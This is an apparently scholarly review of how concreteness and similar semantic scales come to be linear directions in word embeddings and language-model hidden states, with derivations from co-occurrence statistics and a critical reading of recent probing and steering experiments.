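Kozlowski and Boutyline take the opposite view, that the overlap is useful. If the vectors for *kind* and *soft* have something in common, what the model learns about one can carry over to the other. This idea goes back to work on neural networks in the 1980s. The sizes of the cosines favour it. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, but many pairs of scales in Gemma have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and these follow the correlations between the scales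 in human ratings.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the main argument for removing the overlap. A language model scores each possible next word with the dot product of two vectors, one for the preceding text and one for the word. This means that, as in word2vec, a change of coordinates can alter the cosines between word vectors without altering any prediction, so training alone gives no reason to trust those cosines. Yao and colleagues add that only rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve angles.

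Park and colleagues choose a dot product that puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles, and call it a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language (English or French) and gender (male or female) are separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot make both at once.

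To find one, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = u · Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening, which here means multiplying each vector by Σ^(−1/2).

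Reading a concept from a text vector and changing that concept normally require two different vectors. Park and colleagues prove that the causal inner product of the whitened geometry converts one into the other, so pairs such as *king* and *queen* can supply both. Under their definitions, adding the vector for changing a concept changes the probability of that concept but not of concepts separable from it. Their experiments with the language model LLaMA-2 support the theory. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats inner products close to zero after whitening as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, and larger ones as a sign of a remaining association.

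Psychological scales don't fit the assumption well. Kindness and beauty can vary separately, since something can be kind and ugly. But people's ratings of words on such scales are correlated, and the words' positions in Gemma show similar correlations over the whole vocabulary. The argument for right angles therefore works for language and gender but fails for pairs of scales like these.

Defining a concept is also difficult, because the definition relies on pairs of words that differ in only one respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that a single pair can stand for several concepts at once, since *king* and *queen*, for example, are also playing cards. Concreteness, like truthfulness, lacks such pairs, because no word differs from *justice* only in being concrete.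 Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories without a natural opposite, such as whether a word denotes an animal, and tested it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

The strongest criticism of whitening is that it makes almost everything orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the follow-up's analysis with categories that should not be orthogonal. Words for joy have projections near zero on the direction for sadness, though one might expect them to be clearly negative. The result is the same for categories made of unrelated words, such as *toaster*, *penguin* and *cactus*, and for the vectors of an untrained model.

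Finding two whitened directions at right angles is weak evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately. If a model had six words and at least six dimensions, whitening could put all six word vectors at right angles to one another, and any made-up concepts built from separate groups of those words would be orthogonal too. Real vocabularies have far more words than the model has dimensions, so whitening cannot do this exactly, but in thousands of dimensions most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

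The example of joy and sadness is a weaker objection than it seems, and weaker than the results for random categories and untrained vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness, like those for *big* and *small*, can be written as s + d and s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the contrast between them. Their dot product is |s|² − |d|², so they are orthogonal whenever s and d have the same length, whether or not the vectors are whitened.

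Kozlowski and his co-authors found that whitening the embedding matrix before computing the directions lowered the average correlation between the words' positions and the human ratings by about 20 per cent. They argue that people's judgements draw on the variance that the scales share, so removing it makes the positions reflect human meaning less accurately.

The drop may also have come from the small number of words behind each direction. A difference of means computed in whitened space gives words the same scores as a least-squares regression, and Wartena's regression fitted concreteness ratings slightly better than the plain difference of means. But Wartena used thousands of nouns, while each of these 28 directions came from ten pairs of opposites. With so few pairs, the average difference contains a lot of accidental variation, and whitening amplifies any of it that lies in the directions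 where words vary least. With more words, whitening might cause a much smaller drop, or even an improvement. The test also used the vectors at a model's input, whereas Park and colleagues designed their geometry for those at its output.

The two positions partly address different questions. Overlap between the directions helps when predicting how people rate words, and current evidence suggests it is better to leave the vectors unchanged for that purpose. But overlap is a problem, whatever its origin, when the goal is to change one property of a model's output without changing others. In that case it is better to use a direction at right angles to the others, in whichever geometry the model's answers follow.

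Whether the overlap between two particular scales carries meaning is a question one can test. Let e be the evaluation direction and v the direction for another scale, such as kind–cruel, both of length 1. Removing the overlap gives

v′ = v − (v · e)e

If positions on v′ still predict kindness ratings after one subtracts what the evaluation ratings predict, the model represents something about kindness beyond goodness. Otherwise, the kind–cruel direction is mostly another measure of good and bad. Plisiecki did a similar subtraction for dominance, and the remainders contained little that clearly separated anger from fear.

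## Why would learning from text alone produce such directions?

A program that learns word vectors from text alone can pick up concreteness only if concrete and abstract words appear near different words, because it has no experience of objects and isn't trained on human ratings. For concreteness to correspond to a single direction, this difference in context must also shift the vectors of very different words in much the same way.

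### The company that concrete and abstract words keep

*Contextual Characteristics of Concrete and Abstract Words* (Frassinelli, Naumann and colleagues, 2017) counted how often 9,241 nouns from the concreteness norms occurred within 20 words of one another in 16 billion words of English web text. The nouns most strongly associated with *lemon* (rated 5 for concreteness) include *juice*, *cup* and *sugar*, while those for *belief* (rated 1.19) include *religion*, *faith* and *freedom*. The researchers sorted the neighbouring nouns into nine bands of concreteness and adjusted for the number of nouns in each. After this adjustment, the two most concrete bands held 60 per cent of *lemon*'s neighbours and 8 per cent of *belief*'s.

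Those two words are extreme cases. Across all the nouns, each extra point of concreteness went with an increase of about 0.19 points in the average concreteness of a noun's strongest associates. For nouns at opposite ends of the five-point scale, the associates' averages would therefore differ by about three quarters of a point. The tendency is mild, but it covers the whole vocabulary, which matters more than its size.

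Part of the pattern in the counts must come from topic, since a window of 20 words on either side mostly captures what a passage is about. A program could learn something from these counts, but they don't establish whether it would learn concreteness or a mixture of topics.

Wartena also expects verbs of perception to signal concreteness, because people see and touch the things that concrete nouns name. This is plausible, but Wartena did not measure it, and Frassinelli and colleagues counted only nouns. A 2018 study by Naumann and colleagues, which Wartena cites, confirmed that words tend to occur near words of similar concreteness. Abstract words occur in more diverse contexts overall, but in the 2017 counts their neighbours varied less in concreteness than those of concrete nouns.

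### From word counts to vectors

The usual version of skip-gram doesn't compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. It learns to tell a word's real neighbours from k words drawn at random. Each word gets two vectors, w for when it is in the middle and c for when it is a neighbour. Suppose a given pair turns up n₁ times as real neighbours and n₀ times as a random pairing. The training error for that pair is smallest when

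w · c = log(n₁ / n₀)

Random pairings occur in proportion to k · P(w) · P(c), so this is the same as

w · c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, about 0.69 if twice as often, and about −0.69 if half as often. Levy and Goldberg proved this result in 2014, as *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) explains. Training therefore approximates a huge table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each context word, by multiplying two much narrower tables of vectors. This is called matrix factorisation.

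GloVe does something similar with the logarithms of the raw counts, and adds a separate number for each word and each context. *Why So Down?* (2019) reports that these numbers correlate strongly with word frequency, so GloVe in effect factorises a variant of the same table.

Levy and Goldberg's formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to give every word pair its own value. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that their proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real embeddings have a few hundred, so they compress the table, and which patterns survive depends on how strong each one is.

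### How a shift in the table becomes a direction

Let M(w, c) be the table, and suppose that a word's concreteness s(w) changes its association with each context word c by an amount proportional to s(w):

M(w, c) = B(w, c) + s(w) g(c)

Here g(c) is positive for contexts where concrete words tend to appear and negative for contexts where abstract ones do, and B holds everything else. The added term is a rank-one table, meaning every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, g.

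Now hold the context vectors fixed and choose the vector for each word that comes closest to its row of the table, in the sense of least squares. The solution is

w = K⁻¹ Σ M(w, c) c

where the sum runs over all contexts and K is the sum of the tables c cᵀ, which list the products of each context vector's coordinates. This formula is linear in M, so it splits into two parts:

w = b(w) + s(w) u, with u = K⁻¹ Σ g(c) c

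The vector b(w) comes from B. The vector u is the same for every word. It is the result of regressing g on the context vectors, so it minimises Σ (g(c) − u · c)². Each word's vector therefore contains u multiplied by that word's concreteness.

In an invented example, topic (medicine or law) and concreteness affect how strongly each of four words is associated with each of four contexts. Topic raises or lowers each association by 1, and concreteness by 0.5.

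| Word | *bandage* | *symptom* | *bench* | *guilt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *scalpel* | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| *diagnosis* | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| *gavel* | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| *verdict* | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Let the context vectors be (1, 1) for *bandage*, (1, −1) for *symptom*, (−1, 1) for *bench* and (−1, −1) for *guilt*. Then g is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), K is 4 times the identity, and u is (0, 0.5). The word vectors are (1, 0.5) for *scalpel*, (1, −0.5) for *diagnosis*, (−1, 0.5) for *gavel* and (−1, −0.5) for *verdict*, and their dot products with the context vectors reproduce the table exactly. The steps from *diagnosis* to *scalpel* and from *verdict* to *gavel* are both (0, 1).

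The same algebra explains why a difference of means works. Subtracting the average vector of the abstract words from that of the concrete words gives a multiple of u, plus the difference between the two groups' average b(w). If the concrete words are mostly about cooking, that difference points towards cooking.

Projecting a word on u gives b(w) · u + s(w)‖u‖². The order of the words follows s only if the first term varies less than the second or varies along with it, so u can exist without the projections correlating highly with ratings.

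Least squares also simplifies word2vec, which gives some word-context pairs more weight than others in training. If each weight is a factor for the word times a factor for the context, the word's factor cancels and u is still the same for all words. With any other weighting, u can differ between words.

### Strong enough to survive compression

If each of the four words could have only one number, the best approximation would keep the strongest pattern, which is topic. *Scalpel* and *diagnosis* would both get 1, and *gavel* and *verdict* would both get −1. The vectors would not capture concreteness, even though it is clearly present in the table.

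A pattern's strength is the length of the list s times the length of the list g, so it grows with the number of words and contexts involved. A shift of 0.1 across 10,000 words and 10,000 contexts has a strength of 1,000, while a shift of 2 confined to 50 words and 50 contexts has a strength of 100. Random errors of size 1 in every cell of the larger table would produce patterns with a strength of about 200. A small shift across the whole vocabulary, like the one in the noun counts, can therefore outlast both a large shift confined to a few words and considerable random error.

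Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, proved which patterns a close relative of word2vec keeps. They replaced the training error with an approximation that is accurate while the vectors are short, used one vector per word instead of two, and weighted all pairs alike. If r is the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence, the model then factorises a table with entries

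2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

and a model with d dimensions keeps exactly the d strongest patterns. It learns them one after another from a small random start, in a time roughly proportional to 1/λ for a pattern of strength λ. Weak patterns come late, or never if the dimensions run out.

Word2vec itself might not behave this way, so the team trained both models on two billion words of Wikipedia. The two closely matched in the features they learned, the course of their training and their scores on standard tests. The strongest patterns corresponded to topics, which could have obscured a weaker pattern such as concreteness, but the second-largest component of Google's vectors matches concreteness. Arousal has no such component, and a weaker trace in text may be one reason directions fit it less well than valence.

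### Additive in the logarithm

The derivation assumes that concreteness adds the same amount to the logarithm of a co-occurrence ratio whatever else is true of the word, which means it multiplies the ratio itself by a constant. Suppose being concrete and being a tool each double a noun's chance of occurring near *grip*. If the two effects multiply, concrete tools occur near *grip* four times as often as chance, and concreteness adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm for tools and other nouns alike. If the effects add instead, the ratio for concrete tools is 3, and concreteness adds 0.69 for other nouns but only 0.41 for tools. The direction would still put the words in the right order, but the same step along it would correspond to different changes in concreteness for different words.

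Even if attributes added perfectly in the logarithm, they would not add perfectly in the vectors. The formula of Karkada and colleagues gives 0.67 when r is 2, close to the logarithm's 0.69, but when r is 10 it gives 1.64 against 2.30. Its values level off for strongly associated words, so an attribute contributes less when the pair already has a strong reason to occur together.

### The same contexts in every topic

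The function g must also be the same throughout the vocabulary. It may not be, since concrete medical words and concrete legal words appear near different words. Suppose instead that, in the example, concreteness in medicine moves a word towards *bandage* and away from *symptom* without affecting the legal contexts, while concreteness in law affects only the legal contexts. With enough dimensions, the step from *diagnosis* to *scalpel* is then at right angles to the step from *verdict* to *gavel*, so adding the medical step to *verdict* would move it further from *gavel*.

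But the average of the two steps puts both concrete words on one side and both abstract words on the other. If T topics have equally long steps at right angles to each other, each step's length along the average direction is 1/√T of its full length, or a fifth with 25 topics. The direction fails to order the words only if the steps cancel, for example because concrete words tend to occur in a context in one topic and tend not to in another.

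A common direction that captures only a fraction of each local step would rank thousands of words fairly well but be nearly useless for turning one word into another. Wartena found this combination for concreteness, though it could have other explanations, such as senses that differ in much besides concreteness. One could test the idea by estimating g separately from medical and legal nouns and correlating the two estimates across the same context words.

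### A shift or a distance?

Concreteness might also affect which words occur together in a way that no single shift can describe. Under the shift, a word in the middle of the scale is no more associated with concrete words than with abstract ones. But middling words might tend to occur near other middling words, just as words for the 1940s occur near words for the 1950s. The 2026 theory of Karkada and colleagues covers this case, in which the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are on the continuum. A table of such associations has many patterns of decreasing strength. The word vectors lie on a curve, as they do for historical years, and a linear probe can still read a word's position from them, but halving the probe's squared error takes twice as many components.

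The noun counts slightly favour the shift. Frassinelli and colleagues found that nouns' similarity to their nearest neighbours was 0.47 for the most abstract nouns, 0.38 for those rated about 2.5, and 0.43 for the most concrete. If there is a shift, similarity should be lower in the middle, where words are not shifted together in either direction. Ambiguity could also explain this, since many words with middling ratings are ambiguous.

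Wartena's averages suggest that nouns also tend to associate with nouns of similar concreteness. If association fell in proportion to the distance between two nouns on the concreteness scale, and nouns were spread evenly along it, the squared distance between their vectors would grow in proportion to their distance on the scale. The average of the middle third of nouns would then lie off the line between the other two averages by 39 per cent of that line's length. If concreteness only shifted the vectors in one direction, the middle average would lie on the line. In Wartena's English vectors it is off by about 25 per cent. If ambiguity isn't responsible for the bend, concreteness seems to combine a shift with some of this tendency, and a straight line is a simplification that captures the larger part.

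### Theories of linear structure

Most published theories set out to explain analogies such as *king* and *queen*, which demand more of the vectors than putting words in order.

Nobody had explained why a few hundred dimensions approximate the PMI table well, although it has a row for every word in the dictionary. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, proposed an explanation. It assumes that each word has a hidden vector and that text arises from a random walk through the space of these vectors, so words with nearby vectors tend to occur together. If the hidden vectors point equally in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their PMI.

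The assumption of equal spread is the weak point. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that it would make all the main patterns in the table equally strong, whereas their strengths in Wikipedia text vary widely. The objection is serious for the concreteness dimension, because we cannot explain why concreteness is among the largest components if the space has no favoured direction.

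*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, gives an exact criterion. It uses a modified PMI,

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

For a constant offset to link a set of word pairs, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*, every pair must have the same csPMI. For any two pairs, the csPMI of the first words (*king* and *man*) must also equal that of the second words (*queen* and *woman*), and the vectors of all four words must lie in one plane. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the table exactly. *Analogies Explained* (2019), by Allen and Hospedales, proves that, for embeddings that factorise PMI, whether a sum of word vectors equals the vector of another word depends on how well the words in the sum paraphrase that word. It also gives the error terms that appear when the paraphrase is imperfect. Neither theory is easy to apply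 to concreteness, which has no natural pairs.

The model of Korchinski and colleagues comes closest to the derivation above. It describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and assumes that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. The logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio is then a sum with one term per attribute, and each term has the form

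δ + η(a + b) + γab

where a and b are +1 or −1 depending on whether the word and the context word have the attribute. The part that depends on the word is a(η + γb), which is the shift s(w)g(c) with g(c) = η + γb. Words with an attribute attract contexts that share it, as the nouns in the web text do. Korchinski and colleagues prove that with d attributes the table has a rank of at most d + 1, so d + 1 dimensions can reproduce it, and that analogies then hold exactly, however strong or weak each attribute is.

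Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, so the team removed 85 per cent of the words from a simulated vocabulary of 4,096. They also added noise, and analogies still worked very well. They then built vectors from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on 19,544 analogies. Factorising the logarithm of the ratio worked better than factorising the raw ratio, as the model predicts, because the raw ratio contains products of attributes as well as the attributes.

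These checks support the general mechanism, but they used relations such as adjective and superlative or country and nationality. The model's attributes are not graded, as concreteness is, and the researchers acknowledge that the model leaves out words with several senses. It is unclear whether concreteness acts independently of other attributes, and its strong ties to part of speech and countability give some reason to doubt that it does.

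### Many words carry the pattern

An earlier study found that analogies still work after all sentences containing both words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*, are removed. Korchinski and colleagues explain that the offset doesn't depend on those sentences, because thousands of other words occur at different rates near *king* than near *queen*. With 4,096 words, removing each word's pairing with its partner changes the co-occurrence table by a pattern with a strength of at most about 64, while the attribute itself has a strength in the thousands. On Wikipedia data, erasing the counts for such pairs barely lowered accuracy.

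In 2026, Karkada and colleagues found the same for the months of the year. They erased all co-occurrences between months from a table of co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, and the month vectors still formed a circle in the right order when the embeddings had 1,000 dimensions. Words like *ski* and *hurricane* were enough to restore the circle because each is associated with a season, but the numbers *one* to *seventeen* were not enough.

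Something similar probably holds for concreteness, though nobody seems to have tested this. If so, a concreteness direction doesn't depend on sentences that mention perception, or on any small set of words. It would also be hard to remove by filtering the training text, since the words around nearly every noun provide evidence for it.

### From word vectors to language models

A language model's last layer allows almost the same algebra. If h is the hidden state after some text and c is the vector of a possible next token, the model's log-odds between two next tokens c and c′ are

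log [ P(c | text) / P(c′ | text) ] = h · (c − c′)

If replacing an abstract noun with a concrete one shifts each of these log-odds by the same amount in every sentence, and the differences between token vectors span the whole space, then h must shift by the same vector every time. This argument covers only the last layer. The steps between earlier layers and the last one are non-linear, so a constant shift in the last layer does not require a constant shift in earlier ones.

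*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), by Jiang and colleagues, uses a simplified model in which hidden concepts generate the text to argue that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour linear representations. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also analyses a simplified model and concludes that concepts emerge as principal components of the statistics of the training data. Both results concern idealised training, so they make linear directions in large models less surprising but do not show that any particular concept must have one.

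Karkada and colleagues give more direct evidence that word-pair statistics still matter in large models. The curves they calculated for months and historical years match both the word vectors and the hidden states of a language model. Unlike static word vectors, hidden states also depend on context. When the prompt makes clear that *May* means the month, the hidden states of the months come closer to a circle from layer to layer. A noun such as *school* could likewise have different positions on a concreteness direction in different sentences.

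## Do large language models have a concreteness direction, and does moving along it change what they write?

Rating norms and static embeddings have one entry for *window*, whether it appears in "a window in the wall" or "a window of opportunity." In a language model, the word's hidden states could lie near the concrete end of a concreteness direction in the first phrase and closer to the abstract end in the second.

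In most concreteness norms, raters choose which sense of a word to rate, but *CONcreTEXT norms* (Montefinese and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of Italian and English words in sentences. In a 2020 competition to predict such ratings, the best system combined norms for isolated words with vectors that depend on the sentence, so the word and its context both seem to affect the ratings.

Wartena moved from static vectors to hidden states in 2024 and found that concreteness estimates from the hidden states of BERT-like models correlated very highly with human ratings. Unlike BERT, most of today's large language models process text only from left to right, so in *the chain of events led to his downfall* the hidden state at *chain* cannot reflect the words *of events*. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Saptarshi Ghosh and Tianyu Jiang avoided this problem by putting a question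 after the sentence and studying the hidden state at the end of the question.

### Asking for a rating

Ghosh and Jiang asked four models to rate how concrete a noun is in the context of a given sentence, on a scale of 1 to 5. They used 25,000 Wikipedia sentences containing 15,853 different nouns from the norms of Brysbaert and colleagues. They also trained a probe, a neural network with three hidden layers, to predict the noun's rating in the norms from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They then repeated both steps with a prompt that contained the noun but no sentence. The table shows the correlations with the norms.

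| Model | Model's own rating, with sentence | Model's own rating, noun alone | Probe, with sentence | Probe, noun alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The hidden states contain more information about the norms than the models' answers do. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because answering only in whole numbers would lower a perfect correlation to no less than about 0.96.

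The probe may have reached 0.98 partly by memorising nouns. The 25,000 sentences use each noun up to 20 times, and prompts about the same noun are identical when they leave out the sentence. If the researchers built one prompt per sentence and split the prompts at random, at least 38 per cent of the test prompts had an exact copy in the training set. The paper describes an 80–20 split in the main text and ten-fold cross-validation in the appendix, and doesn't mention in either place keeping all the prompts for a noun on the same side of the split.

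Duplicates probably don't explain the whole 0.98 correlation, though. Even if the probe had reproduced every duplicate's rating exactly, it would have needed a correlation of about 0.94 or more on the other nouns to reach 0.98 overall. The norms have been public since 2014, so they may also have been in the models' training text.

The correlations may be lower with a sentence because the models take context into account, while the probe's target is the rating of the noun in isolation. The pattern at most layers also fits this explanation. With a sentence, the correlation peaks in the early layers and then declines, although it rises again somewhat towards the end, most of all in Gemma2. But the layout of the prompt can also lower the correlation. When Ghosh and Jiang tried prompts in which several words followed the noun, the correlation fell from about 0.98 to around 0.80, a drop about as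 large as the one with a sentence. They used the prompt with the highest correlation for their experiments.

### Literal and figurative uses of the same noun

A better test uses sentences whose context changes the noun's meaning in a known way. Ghosh and Jiang took 600 nouns rated above 4.5 and had another language model, GPT-5.1, write one literal and one figurative sentence for each. In one pair, the literal sentence describes a storm damaging a roof, and the figurative one describes a company policy putting a roof on salaries. Two people checked the sentences and accepted all 600 literal ones and 572 of the figurative ones. Ghosh and Jiang also removed 14 cases in which the noun had a different sense but was not figurative, such as *root* in "square root", and kept 500 pairs.

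Choosing nouns from the top of the scale was sensible. *Beyond concreteness* lists *side* among the words that raters disagree on, and such a word's rating would have been a poor baseline for measuring a sentence's effect on the word.

The researchers applied the probes trained on Wikipedia sentences to these pairs and subtracted each noun's published rating from the prediction:

δ = predicted concreteness − rating in the norms

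In Llama, the average δ was positive for literal sentences and negative for figurative ones, and the two groups separated from layer 2 onwards. The other three models behaved similarly. Because the same nouns appear in both groups, the difference cannot be explained by a noun's identity, frequency, spelling or countability, which are the properties hardest to separate from concreteness in static embeddings.

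However, the separation could come from the rest of the sentence. The literal sentence about a roof contains *storm* and *repairs*, and the figurative one contains *policy* and *salaries*. Concrete nouns tend to appear with other concrete words, so a hidden state that reflected only the average concreteness of the whole sentence would also separate the two groups. The separation at layer 2 makes this more likely, since after two layers the last token's state probably reflects which words the prompt contains more than how they fit together. Testing sentences that put a literal noun in abstract surroundings, such as *the committee postponed its decision on the roof*, would help distinguish the two explanations.

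The effect was weaker for verbs. The probe gave *grasped* a higher score in *grasped the ball* than in *grasped the opportunity*, but the gap between literal and figurative verbs was small in the middle and later layers. Ghosh and Jiang suggest that figurative use changes the concreteness of verbs less than that of nouns.

They acknowledge that they had no human ratings of concreteness in context. They point instead to the probe's correlation of about 0.98 with human ratings, but that correlation is for nouns without a sentence, so it doesn't test the probe on words in context. Ratings like those in *CONcreTEXT norms* would allow a direct check.

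### One axis for every layer

To find a direction, Ghosh and Jiang went back to the Wikipedia sentences and kept those whose noun has a rating of at least 4 (2,256 sentences) or at most 2 (2,116 sentences). At each layer l they computed a difference of means from the hidden states of the prompt's last token:

w_l = (average for high-rated nouns) − (average for low-rated nouns)

This gives one vector per layer. They stacked the vectors into a table and applied singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis. The first direction it returns is the vector u of length one that maximises

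Σ (w_l · u)²

summed over all layers. They used this single u as the concreteness axis for the whole model.

They measured how well the axis separates literal from figurative sentences by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen literal sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen figurative one. If two literal sentences have projections of 5 and 3, and two figurative ones have 4 and 1, the literal sentence is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC works like pairwise rank accuracy, but it only compares items from different groups.

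On the 500 pairs, the AUROC reached about 0.90 from the middle layers to the last in all four models. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, 0.90 corresponds to group averages 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the best cut-off would classify about 82 per cent of the sentences correctly. This is a strong result for an axis computed from different nouns and different sentences. The axis was built from contrasts such as *table* against *justice*, but it also separates a literal *ladder* from the corporate *ladder*.

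Ghosh and Jiang conclude that the models compress concreteness into a single direction in their later layers, but the evidence for compression is weaker than the evidence for the direction. The sum above gives most weight to the longest vectors, and hidden states usually grow longer from layer to layer. Suppose a model had two layers with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 10). The decomposition would return u = (0, 1), which separates concrete from abstract nouns at the second layer but not at the first, even though each layer has its own direction that separates them. An axis weighted towards the late layers will work better there whether or not the model has compressed concreteness. Measuring the AUROC of each layer's own w_l would settle whether compression occurs.

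The paper also reports that the AUROC fell when the researchers used the first two, three or four directions from the decomposition instead of one, and takes this as further evidence that concreteness is one-dimensional. But the researchers scored a sentence by averaging its projections on the k directions, and the average of several projections is proportional to the projection on a single new direction:

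(h · v₁ + h · v₂) / 2 = h · (v₁ + v₂) / 2

The new direction is 45 degrees from the first one for k = 2 and 60 degrees from it for k = 4. The experiment therefore compared the first direction with worse ones. A classifier that could weight the two projections separately would do at least as well on its training data as one that used only the first.

The axis may also partly reflect high and low ratings, because the prompt asks for a number and the researchers read the hidden state just before the model produces it. At the last layer, the hidden state determines the odds between tokens. If a model is about to answer 5 for *table* and 2 for *justice*, the difference of means at that layer must therefore point partly from the token 2 towards the token 5. A question about price or pleasantness would produce such a direction too. Comparing the "concreteness" axis with one computed from such a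 question would show how much of it separates high from low answers. The study did not include this comparison, but it did use the axis for two tasks in which the model gives no rating.

### Recognising figurative language

The first task was to detect figurative nouns in six existing datasets, two each for idioms, metaphors and metonymy. In metonymy, a word stands for something connected with it, as in *the city opposes the policy*, where *the city* means the people in it. Ghosh and Jiang projected the noun's hidden state onto the axis, without training on these datasets, and compared the result with a neural network trained on each dataset using the full hidden state. The cells show the AUROC times 100, first for the axis and then for the trained network.

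| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGPIE (idioms) | 95.2 / 98.5 | 94.3 / 97.2 | 97.4 / 98.7 | 93.6 / 98.8 |
| EPIE (idioms) | 95.3 / 99.2 | 93.1 / 97.9 | 97.6 / 98.6 | 91.7 / 98.5 |
| VUA (metaphors) | 95.7 / 97.6 | 93.1 / 97.0 | 96.7 / 98.8 | 94.1 / 98.8 |
| MUNCH (metaphors) | 93.2 / 95.1 | 92.0 / 96.3 | 96.5 / 98.6 | 93.2 / 97.9 |
| ConMeC (metonymy) | 60.2 / 62.6 | 55.4 / 59.4 | 61.2 / 61.5 | 59.3 / 66.5 |
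| MetFuse (metonymy) | 85.7 / 96.3 | 85.5 / 97.0 | 86.2 / 98.2 | 85.3 / 97.5 |

A word's position on the concreteness axis, a single number, detects idioms and metaphors nearly as well as a network with access to all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's hidden state. The paper attributes the weaker results for metonymy to the word still referring to something fairly concrete. When a city's name stands for its residents, for example, they are as visible as its buildings, so the axis has less of a shift to detect. We would expect this weakness from a concreteness axis, but a general detector of unusual word use would have no obvious reason to do worse on metonymy.

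On MetFuse, the axis recovers at most 89 per cent of the trained network's performance, although the paper claims that it consistently recovers more than 95 per cent. Llama's axis scores 85.7 there against the network's 96.3, and the other models do no better. Four of the other 20 comparisons also fall short of 95 per cent, three of them for GPT-OSS-20B. These percentages overstate how much the axis recovers, because guessing already scores 50. Measured from that baseline, Llama's axis recovers 77 per cent of the network's advantage on MetFuse. On ConMeC the trained network itself is only slightly better than guessing, so matching it means little.

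The trained network may also be a weak baseline, since it used the last layer while the axis used a middle layer chosen for good separation. The paper has no baseline that looks up each noun's rating in the norms. The literal and metaphorical examples from VUA may not contain the same nouns, so if people use some kinds of noun metaphorically more than others, part of the 95.7 could come from the choice of nouns rather than context.

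### Rewriting sentences along the axis

The second task was steering. Adding concreteness to a static vector had done little to bring out a word's concrete sense, but a language model allows a more direct test because we can see what it writes. Ghosh and Jiang asked each model to rewrite a sentence "clearly and naturally", in a prompt that did not mention figures of speech. While the model wrote, they added 40u to its hidden state at one layer to push it towards the concrete end, or subtracted 40u to push it towards the abstract end. They used 100 figurative sentences for the concrete push and 100 literal ones for the abstract push, all from the GPT-5.1 pairs. Two people who had not checked the original pairs then judged whether each rewritten sentence was literal or figurative. The table gives the number of successes out of 100.

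| Model | Layer | Literal to figurative, steered | Literal to figurative, unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered | Figurative to literal, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 12 | 0 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 10 | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| Gemma2-9B | 27 | 9 | 0 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 75 | 39 |

Steering changed the text in both directions and in all four models, but it worked better towards the concrete end. Without steering, Llama left 58 sentences figurative, and steering that way made a net 29 of them, or half, literal. Steering towards the abstract end changed about one literal sentence in nine. Gemma's gain of 15 sentences is the least certain, at about twice the standard error for two separate samples of 100.

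These results also make it less likely that the axis only separates high answers from low ones. A direction that only raised the probability of a 5 over a 2 would not be expected to remove metaphors from a rewritten sentence.

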